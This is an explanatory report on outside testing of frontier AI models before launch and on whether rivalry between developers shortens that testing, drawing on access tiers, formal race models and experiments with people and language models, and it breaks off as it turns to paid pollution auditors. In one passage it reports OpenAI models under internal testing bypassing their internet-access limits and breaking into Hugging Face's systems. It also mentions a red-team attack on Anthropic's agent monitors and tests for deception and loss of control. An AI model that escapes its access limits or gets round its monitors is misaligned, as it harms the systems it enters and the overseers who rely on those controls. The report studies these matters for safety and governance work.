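# Outside scrutiny of new AI systems before launch, and how competition between developers affects it

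## Outside examination before launch and the claim about rivalry

Before a company releases a new AI model, it usually tests the model for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour. Sometimes it lets outsiders test the model too. The best-known frontier developers, companies that train models among the most capable of their time, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For most of the field's short history, no law required them to allow outside testing. The developer chose the testers, gave them the model, set the deadline and decided what anyone could publish. Critics argue that a company that fears a rival's launch will give outsiders less time and less access.

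### From training to system card

Before launch, a developer trains a model on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, saving versions called checkpoints along the way. Outsiders have had almost no part in this stage. But developers often use a model internally before offering it to anyone else, and this internal deployment can itself cause damage. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally bypassed their limits on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) use the break-in to argue that outsiders need to examine a developer's internal systems as well as its finished models.

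The developer's internal tests overlap with training and include automated question sets, simulated tasks, and red-teaming, in which specialists try to defeat the model's safeguards. Much of the industry's testing is still only internal, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

If the developer wants outside tests, it usually lets an external evaluator query a checkpoint through an API, which lets the evaluator's software send requests and receive answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model at work, such as its written chain of reasoning. White-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity. Separately, an evaluator may get training data, source code, logs, or a "helpful-only"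 variant of the model that does not refuse requests. When a model refuses a request, a black-box tester cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or is declining to show it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) therefore asks for the helpful-only variant, permission to switch safeguards off and train the model further, and regular talks with the company's own testers.

Time matters as much. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, sets out three tiers of work:

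- Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
- Manual attempts to draw out a model's abilities, with some expert red-teaming, take another one to two weeks.
- Full red-teaming, and trials of how much a model helps people with a task, can take several weeks.

A worrying result in one tier triggers the next, so a testing window of a few days leaves time for the automated tests but little time to follow up on what they find. The final version of a model also tends to arrive late, so the institute has considered doing most of its work on an earlier "proxy" model. The institute says it is an open scientific question how similar the two models must be for the results to carry over.

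Managers then decide whether to release the system by weighing the results against the company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Outsiders can supply evidence but do not make the decision. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

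The developer publishes a system card with the model, which reports on its tests, risks and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues found that many cards mention outside testers only in general terms and leave out their methods. Once the product is on sale, anyone can examine it within the terms of service, but developers often change a model after launch without showing evaluators the new version first.

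Evaluators with privileged access have tested mainly for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers and for deception. A biological test may check whether the model can coach someone through a difficult procedure. In a cyber test, the model may have to break into a practice computer system and find a hidden marker. Tests for loss of control check whether a model deceives its overseers or can carry out long tasks in ways that limit human oversight.

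Social harms get less attention. Some are easy to test for. For example, testers can check for bias by sending pairs of requests that differ only in a name or gender. UK AISI also studies whether models can manipulate people's beliefs and whether they give safe advice. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is much harder to detect because it builds up over many conversations, while most outside assessments cover harms that appear in a single use. Brundage and colleagues found that company policies only partly cover such effects on users and that the Californian and New York laws on frontier AI omit them. Giving testers more time and deeper access would not help much with harms that nobody is testing for.

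### Who does the testing

Researchers classify tests by who carries them out. In first-party evaluation the developer tests its own model, in second-party evaluation it hires a contractor, and in third-party evaluation a body independent of the developer runs the tests. *FLARE-AI* (2026) treats these as points on a spectrum of independence, which fits practice better than three separate categories would. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) credit third parties with three advantages: there are thousands of potential testers, they come from more varied backgrounds than a company's staff, and they have no commercial or contractual tie to the developer.

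Full third-party evaluation is nearly impossible before launch, because nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's agreement, which usually takes the form of a confidential contract. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets more workable terms. It calls for the evaluator to keep full editorial control, for no frontier developer to own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and for no payment to depend on the findings. A developer can still pay an evaluator for its work under these terms. Most pre-launch testing by outsiders falls somewhere between second- and third-party evaluation, so readers need to know who paid for a test and who could edit the report to judge how independent it was.

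The field of outside testing is small. METR, a non-profit, tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own and has begun to examine developers' internal monitoring. Apollo Research specialises in deception, SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Irregular works on cyber risks. Transluce favours evaluating models by examining their internal workings. Among government bodies, UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and publishes the most about its methods and results. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far fewer resources but has also tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release.

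### Disclosure, access and influence

People who call a developer "open" or "closed" may be referring to disclosure, access or influence. Disclosure is what the company tells the public. Access is what it lets evaluators see and do. Influence is whether the evaluators' findings can change the safeguards, the launch date or the decision to launch at all.

A developer can give outside evaluators broad access to its systems while restricting what they publish. OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo Research gives Apollo unreleased models, checkpoints and training data, which is deep access by the standards of the field. The commentator thezvi reproduces the disclosure terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then say how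 the redaction affects its conclusions, though readers would not always be able to check the evidence behind them.

Influence is the hardest of the three to observe. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-launch tests by UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems that developers fixed before release, which shows that findings can change a product. Companies seldom say whether findings have changed a launch date. Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide that a model is ready for the public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

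Rivalry may affect outside testers' access, public reporting and the response to test results in different ways. A developer in a hurry might cut access but still publish a long system card, since its own staff can write one without waiting for anyone else. Or it might give testers their full time and ignore what they find.

### From GPT-4 to 2026

In 2022 and early 2023, OpenAI had outside specialists red-team GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, evaluated both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before launch. In 2024, AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, found very little public evidence that such testing had become routine. METR seemed to have had no special access since Claude 2. The only recent case the website could find of a developer sharing an unreleased model with an outside evaluator was Google DeepMind's sharing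 with UK AISI, which was minimal.

The finding depends on a distinction between red-teaming and model evaluation. By AI Lab Watch's rough figures, a red-teamer improvises for about 10 hours, while an evaluation team runs a suite of tests that took some 10,000 hours to build. Google DeepMind gave outside groups several weeks with a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro and the option to turn off the safety filters. AI Lab Watch missed this at first and later corrected its account. It also relied on public information, so it could not have found tests that both sides kept confidential. The finding seems sound as a statement about specialist evaluation that the public could know about.

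Outside testing has grown since then. Brundage and colleagues reported that by January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with private evaluators and government institutes, although testing periods rarely lasted more than a few weeks. They found that Google DeepMind used outside testers but usually did not name them, and that Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. They knew of no outside pre-launch testing of Chinese models. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

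The growth in outside scrutiny counts against the crude version of the critics' claim, that competition drives scrutiny out. It does not rule out a narrower version, that companies accept less scrutiny, or worse scrutiny, than they would without rivals. Most of the argument is about the narrower version, which is much harder to settle because nobody can observe the same companies without rivals.

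### The claim as a causal chain

The usual worry, described by Bengio and colleagues, is that a company delaying a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Brundage and colleagues describe the same pressure within companies, where a safety team may face demands to narrow its tests or sign off early to meet a deadline. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general's allegation of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The researchers describe an incentive, but this does not show how often companies act on it.

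To test the claim it helps to break it into links:

1. A rival's launch, or the expectation of one, brings a developer's launch date forward or stops it from slipping back.
2. To keep the date, the developer cuts the testing window, the access level or the disclosure.
3. Harms then reach users or the public that fuller scrutiny would have caught.

Each link between competition and missed harm can fail even if the others hold. A developer may rush a launch without shortening the outside tests, by starting them earlier. It may also cut the tests and miss nothing, because its own staff found the same problems or there were none to find. The link from weaker testing to missed harm is the hardest to establish. A flaw that surfaces after launch does not show that the testers needed more time, since no pre-launch test can anticipate every way a model will fail. Stronger evidence would be a flaw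 that evaluators could have found with more time or deeper access, along with some reason to think the company would have acted on it.

Rivalry could also have the opposite effect. Bommasani and colleagues argue that where companies must publish their safety measures and outsiders verify them, shortcuts become visible and competition turns into a "race to the top". That outcome depends on buyers or regulators being able to see the difference. Where system cards are vague, a careful company gains little from being careful. The effect of rivalry on openness may therefore differ between companies and markets, and a fair test must be able to detect an effect in either direction.

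### Other reasons for closed doors

Even a developer with no rivals would have reasons to keep evaluators out, or to give them little time.

Trade secrets and security are the reasons given most often for limiting outside access. Evaluators who work on a company's premises may see sensitive material by accident, as Charnock and colleagues note, and some details of biological or cyber tests would help an attacker if published. If these concerns explain low openness, access should be limited all year, whether or not a competitor is about to launch, and it should widen once evaluators work under strict security controls. But secrets are valuable largely because rivals exist, so competition can cause secrecy without affecting the launch date. Evidence of secrecy therefore does not rule out rivalry as a cause, though it points to a different mechanism and remedy.

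Legal exposure would produce a different pattern. A developer that fears lawsuits or embarrassment has reason to let evaluators examine a system but restrict what they write down or publish. Evaluators would then see more than they could disclose, and legal protection for both them and the developer should narrow that gap.

Evaluators are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on this kind of testing, with roughly 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Outside tests also take up the time of the developer's engineers. If capacity is the constraint, evaluators would be turning down offers and leaving out less risky models, and testing windows would lengthen as they hire. If evaluators had staff free but were refused more time, that would suggest another cause. Rivalry can still add to a capacity shortage, because several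 companies launching in the same month will compete for the same few teams.

The remaining explanations for shorter testing windows are more innocent. A new release may be a small update to a model that outsiders have already examined, in which case windows should be shorter for smaller gains in capability. Or testing may have become faster. UK AISI designs its evaluations and drafts the format of its reports before it receives a model, so that testing can begin at once. If faster testing explained the shorter windows, evaluators would run as many tests as before, miss no more problems, and not complain about having too little time.

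A long-run decline in testing time doesn't show which of these explanations is correct, because competition, frequent small releases and automation have all increased over the same years, and each could be expected to shorten testing. A comparison of two similar models from one developer would be better evidence, if the same evaluators tested both with the same tools and one launched in a quiet month and the other a week before a competitor's model. Without such a pair, the most direct evidence is a document or testimony about why the company chose the launch date.

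## Formal models of rivals who trade safety for speed

Theorists have used formal models to study the effect of rivalry. They write down what each company wants, what it can do and what it knows about the others, then work out what a self-interested company would choose. Such models can show what could follow from their assumptions, but not what companies actually do. In the models below, the theorists chose the values of the main quantities rather than measuring them.

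### A single race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model on which much of the later work builds. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that wipes out the prize for everyone.

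A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Between companies, e mostly reflects money rather than hatred. It is low if the runner-up keeps a healthy business and close to 1 if the winner takes the whole market.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader would like as much safety as it can afford without losing first place. How much that is depends on the laggard's options:

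- If the laggard stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s, where s is the leader's safety.
- To overtake, the laggard has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions than the leader, so its own safety must fall below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then just under s − Δ.
- Staying behind is at least as good when (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

So the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. This formula and the reasoning behind it are the same as in the original paper.

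With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40%. In the second case, the laggard has no reason to try to overtake. It would have to cut its safety to just under 0.3, for a payoff of about 0.3, and it gets half of 0.6, also 0.3, if it stays behind.

In this model, the trailing developer never wins, and its precautions never affect the outcome. All the danger comes from the leader cutting safety to stay ahead. A company might therefore shorten its testing because of a rival whose product turns out to be worse, which would make the effect of rivalry hard to spot afterwards.

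More teams usually make disaster more likely, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If e = 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, and the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. More teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. If capability also matters much more than corner-cutting (μ = 6, with e = 0.5), the paper's formulas give a risk of about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

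### What rivals know about each other

The most surprising result in the paper is about information. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
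|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, capability matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, capability matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind gains little on average from skimping on safety. Whether it is better for teams to know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own, or only their own, depends on the model's other parameters.

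This comparison relies on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model of two states racing for a military technology, a higher score only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter m, called decisiveness. By their formula, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, the result of the earlier model.

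In this version, teams that learn their capabilities are far apart compete less, and teams that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. The second effect is larger only when small leads are very decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous above m = 6 and safer below it. For AI companies, the effect depends on whether launching two weeks before a rival wins the market or only a few early customers.

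The historical cases in the paper show both effects. In 1957 the United States learned from the Soviet launch of Sputnik that its rival was slightly ahead, and it sped up a satellite programme that it had not treated as urgent. Most states without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are and do not try to catch up. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since other cases might have fitted it less well.

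Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's and enmity is at its maximum, then under their formula teams with no information each choose half as much safety as before, unless they were already at the cap. Each team bears all of the lost speed from its own caution but controls only half of the risk. This version seems closer to the AI industry, where the second-best model is also sold and can also do harm.

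A large lead does not always make a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the paper as also finding that a larger gap raises the risk between very hostile rivals. A laggard with little to lose may gamble, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) ran a behavioural test of this possibility.

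### A race of many steps

In the models so far, each team chooses its precautions once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) lets teams choose again at every step of a longer race. A safe step costs c and moves a team forward at speed 1, while an unsafe step costs nothing and moves it at a faster speed, v (written s in the paper). Each step brings in a small income, and the first team to finish takes a large prize, or splits it in a tie. A team that always plays unsafe loses everything with probability p, and a team that plays unsafe half the time runs half that risk. Teams in a simulated population tend to copy whoever is earning more, rather than calculate their best strategy.

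When the race is short and the prize is far larger than the income along the way, only v and p matter. Suppose that unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast, that p is 60%, and that the prize is worth 100 for each step of a safe race. A team's average payoff per step is then:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team plays safe | 50 | 0 |
| Team plays unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Each team gets 50 if both play safe and 30 if both play unsafe, so both would prefer a safe race. But each team does better by playing unsafe, whatever its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of how two sides pursuing their own interests can both end up worse off.

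With the same payoffs, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when (1 − p)v < 1, or p > 1 − 1/v. Safe play spreads through the population only if it also earns more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires p > 1 − 1/(3v). Between these two thresholds, unsafe play prevails even though all the teams would do better if they all played safe. At v = 1.5, this range runs from 33% to 78%, and it widens when more than two teams race.

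In the upper part of the range, above 67%, a team facing a safe rival does best by playing safe too, because the extra speed no longer makes up for the risk. Unsafe play still prevails, because a safe team gets nothing if its rival turns out to be unsafe. The teams lack assurance about each other, and trustworthy evidence that the rival is being careful could be enough to solve this problem. Below 67%, a team with the same evidence would only learn that it could win by playing unsafe.

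The model's definition of "better for all" also has a weakness. Han and colleagues measure social welfare as the average payoff of the racing teams. When p is below the lower threshold, they conclude that unsafe development is the preferred outcome, and they call this region the "innovation zone". But their measure leaves out people outside the race who would suffer from a disaster, so the conclusion that no regulation is needed in that zone does not carry over to products that can harm the public.

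How often teams play unsafely also depends on which teams compete with each other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the same race on networks. Placing teams on a regular grid, where each competes only with its neighbours, changed almost nothing. When a few teams competed with very many others and most competed with few, unsafe play became much less common for almost all values of risk and speed. Frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers, so they are probably closer to the original model, in which any team can compete with any other.

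### What the models imply for outside testing

An outside test costs a developer time, and it may reveal secrets. The models treat these costs separately.

If a developer needs 26 weeks to build and launch a model, and outside testing adds three more, skipping the test makes it about 1.12 times as fast. In Han's model, the range in which unsafe play wins out against everyone's interest then runs from about 10% to 70%. The upper end would still be near 67% if the test took a single day, because the model assumes that the first team to finish takes the whole prize, however narrow its win. That assumption fits poorly with a market in which several developers launch similar models within weeks of each other and all keep their customers.

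The lower end of the range is more of a problem for the critics' claim. The risk that skipping one outside test will ruin the company is probably far below 10%. At such a low risk, two rivals in the model both do better by skipping the test, and so would a developer with no rivals, because skipping it is the better choice whenever (1 − p)v is more than 1. If that describes the real situation, testing is weak mainly because developers do not bear the harm they may do to others, and removing the competition would not fix that.

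The Armstrong model more usefully predicts that a developer's precautions depend on its lead. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival could give evaluators several weeks and still launch first, but one only a few days ahead could not. The number of competitors matters mainly because it affects how close the nearest one is. A comparison of launches in quiet and crowded months should therefore measure how close managers believed the nearest rival was, since they often do not know its actual progress.

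Outside testing also differs from "safety" in these models in two ways. Safety in the models lowers the chance of disaster directly, while a test lowers it only if somebody acts on the result. A developer could cut the outside test and put the same effort into its own safeguards, leaving s unchanged. Safety in the models also always slows development, while a test that runs alongside other launch preparations may add no delay. UK AISI designs its tests before it receives a model, which reduces the delay and so the incentive to skip the test.

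### Disclosing capability and disclosing safety

The second drawback, the exposure of secrets, again raises the question of what rivals know. "Transparency" can mean telling rivals how capable a system is or how carefully the developer has tested and protected it, and the two kinds of disclosure can have opposite effects.

In the Armstrong model, news about capability is dangerous when it shows that two teams are close. An outside evaluator's report could have this effect if it revealed that an unreleased system can carry out cyberattacks that no earlier system could. A competitor would learn how far behind it was and might hurry.

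One strategy in Han's race model is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move, which only works if a team can see what precautions the rival took. The model also includes a chance that an unsafe team is found out, in which case buyers don't use its product and it earns nothing for that step. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, a high chance of exposure keeps unsafe play rare. In a short race, a high chance of exposure makes little difference because a team that has lost some sales can still win the prize.

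System cards and evaluators' reports usually contain information about both capabilities and safety. A test for dangerous biological knowledge, for example, measures a capability, and the result also determines which safeguards the model needs. But the two can be partly separated. An evaluator could publish how long it had for testing, what access it got and whether the safeguards held, and give the detailed capability results only to the developer and a government. By the Armstrong model's logic, this would keep most of the benefit of publishing and avoid much of the harm.

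Two recent papers weaken the case for keeping capability secret. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, there is no longer an equilibrium in which both always race, but there is still one in which they hold back. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Disclosing capability reduces the danger in this model because hidden progress lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

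The papers disagree mainly because their assumptions about time differ. Armstrong's teams choose once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's moves, so each knows that trying to pull ahead will start a race. Real developers launch several models a year and can respond to one another, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a company that believes one particular launch will decide the market, or that its next model will put it permanently ahead, is closer to the situation Armstrong describes.

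Even quick and reliable news about a rival's conduct can backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that each decide when to stop development for good. If each sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If the news travels too slowly, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium. At speeds in between, faster detection can cause problems for firms that only partly trust each other. It makes waiting for proof that the rival has stopped more attractive, so a firm that would have stopped unconditionally may now wait. More transparency can therefore prevent an early stop, until still more transparency makes one possible again.

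### When competition raises safety

In the race models, safety mostly puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. But developers also have selfish reasons to be careful, because some customers will pay for safe products, a company can lose its good reputation, and courts can make it pay for harm. Competition can strengthen these reasons, which is how the "race to the top" that Bommasani and colleagues hope for would work.

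The Armstrong model can also include customers who demand safety. Suppose each unit of safety still reduces speed by one unit but adds k units to the score through sales. The score becomes c − (1 − k)s, and the same derivation gives the leader a safety level of Δ/(e(1 − k)). With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, safety rises from 0.3 when k = 0 to 0.6 when k = 0.5. If k is more than 1, precautions raise the score, so every team wants full safety and competition puts careless teams at a disadvantage. But if customers can't distinguish a well-tested model from a badly tested one, k is close to 0 however much they care about safety. A credible outside evaluator would raise k, so the developer would have a commercial reason to invite one.

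Liability makes a disaster worse for the team that causes it. In the original model, that team ends up with 0, the same as everyone else. Suppose it must also pay a penalty as large as the prize. At e = 1, the laggard then has no reason to overtake if that means cutting its safety below 0.5, because it would be more likely to pay the penalty than to win the prize. A leader 0.3 ahead can therefore raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.8. This requires a court that can trace the harm to the right company and a company that can pay. A developer bankrupted by a disaster can't pay for all the harm, so liability deters ordinary harms better than the catastrophes that the race models are about.

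Firms may also hold back because a disaster would hurt them all. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of society's losses. For an AI developer, the shared loss might be a ban or a collapse in public trust after a competitor's accident. Smaller harms to one company's users would not have this effect, and might even send customers to its rivals.

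Whether competition lowers or raises safety in these models depends first on how much of the prize the winner takes. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning a race to human-level AI would let the winner dominate the losers completely. They write mainly about states, but the point applies even more to companies, which can usually survive in second place. Companies could also agree to share the prize. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to the Armstrong model a promise by every team to donate part of any enormous profits. If the teams pledge half and value the donations as much as their own profits, their effective enmity (e) halves. With a lead of 0.3 and an initial e of 1, this raises safety from 0.3 to 0.6.

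The results also depend on whether precautions delay a launch, whether customers and rivals can observe them, and who bears the losses when they fail. The models predict that close rivals will cut testing if the winner takes nearly everything, testing takes weeks away from other work, and outsiders can't tell whether it was done well. If the market has room for several sellers, and if buyers insist on independent evidence, a developer that skips testing loses sales. This can also vary among one company's customers. A bank that buys a model for its staff may demand an evaluator's report, while most users of a free chatbot will never ask for one.

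## Experiments on racing and on paid auditors

The formal models assume that a developer cuts corners when it benefits from doing so. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han in July 2026, tested whether people behave that way in a simple game with small stakes. Paid volunteers played a version of the race of many steps, which Han had helped to devise. The game has no outside examiner, so the evidence on examiners comes from other industries, where researchers have studied what happens when a firm chooses and pays its own inspector.

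### A race between two people

Domingos and Han recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and analysed the choices of 338 of them, who played in pairs. Each player took the role of a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 0.2 chance of being the last. Between rounds, the players saw each other's choices and positions.

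Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Playing Unsafe also earned more in each round. Against a Safe rival it earned 2.4 points, compared with 1 for playing Safe, and against an Unsafe rival it earned 2 points, compared with 0.6.

Choosing Unsafe carried the risk of a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. It applied only to players who won or tied.

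The researchers pre-registered their main predictions, filing them publicly before collecting data. They expected people facing a 90% maximum risk to play Safe more often than people facing 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group, and their choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe play.

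Domingos and Han added the 10% group later. Its players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time (one caption in the paper reverses the direction). The difference from each of the other groups is only just statistically significant. About 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the groups were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

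The payoffs help to explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize, and in a nine-round race it carries only a ninth of the maximum risk. A player's average earnings in such a race would be:

| Player's choices (rival always Safe) | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
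| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

Even at the highest risk, a single Unsafe step brings a large gain if the rival does not respond. But the rival sees the step and can catch up only by taking an Unsafe step too. In the AI market, such a small lead would rarely be worth so much.

### How players responded to their rivals

After the main predictions failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Patterns found this way are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because a researcher who tries many comparisons will find some by chance.

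The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the most detailed statistical model, the odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it) were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one (a coefficient of 0.607 on a logarithmic scale). This estimate is for players who had just played Safe themselves and whose position in the race was average. If such a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move, the chance after an Unsafe move would be about 65%.

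The size of this effect is uncertain. In the researchers' pre-registered model, which gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play, the coefficient is only 0.282 (an odds ratio of about 1.3) and is just short of statistical significance. Rivals may still have influenced each other, since a pair's high baseline could come from their earlier moves. As Domingos and Han point out, each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so neither estimate isolates the effect of the rival's last move.

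The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker still. In the most detailed model, being one step further behind raises the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant (p = 0.113) if the model leaves out the player's first-round choice. In simpler models that assume position has the same effect whatever the players did in the previous round, players who are ahead seem slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The effect of position is hard to isolate partly because Unsafe moves put people in the lead, so the leaders include many players who were already inclined to take risks.

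The study's main limitation as evidence for the critics' claim about rivalry is that competition never varied. Every player had one rival and raced for the same prize under the same rules. The study therefore shows how people behaved within a competition, but not how much Unsafe play the competition caused. People playing alone might also have chosen Unsafe more than half the time, since it paid more in every round. Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but to test that advice they would need to randomly assign some players to weaker competition, such as a prize that left more for the runner-up, or to no competition.

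Players in the game also have better information than companies do. A player knows how careful the rival was in the last round, whereas a developer usually sees a competitor's launch date and has to guess how much testing came before it. A setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk, so the experiment cannot show whether people would be more careful if others might get hurt.

### The same game with language models

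In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, repeated the game with language models in place of people (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Each model received a prompt with the rules and the state of the race, then chose Safe or Unsafe, and separate software calculated the result.

In races between two companies, the team compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while GPT-5-nano barely responded to the risk. People's sequences of choices varied far more than those of any single model.

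Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, which the human experiment had not tried. These used only two small OpenAI models, with ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies:

| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

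Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew. But these figures don't isolate the effect of more competitors, because the payoffs also changed. When every company plays Safe, each gains a third of a point per round in a race of three, gains nothing in a race of four, and loses a fifth of a point in a race of five. The prompts also became longer, and the team ran no matching two-company races.

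The results are weak evidence of how executives would behave. A model that plays this game has no salary, reputation or legal liability at stake, and its choices depend heavily on how the researchers describe its role. Changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, average Unsafe play was between 49% and 62%, whatever their attitude to risk.

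A model may also play without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move changed the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. The researchers describe their findings as exploratory and limited to the models and prompts they used.

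### When a firm pays its own auditor

The racing experiments concern the developer's choices, but outside scrutiny can also fail because of the examiner's incentives, particularly when the examiner depends on the company for work. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's environmental regulator and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

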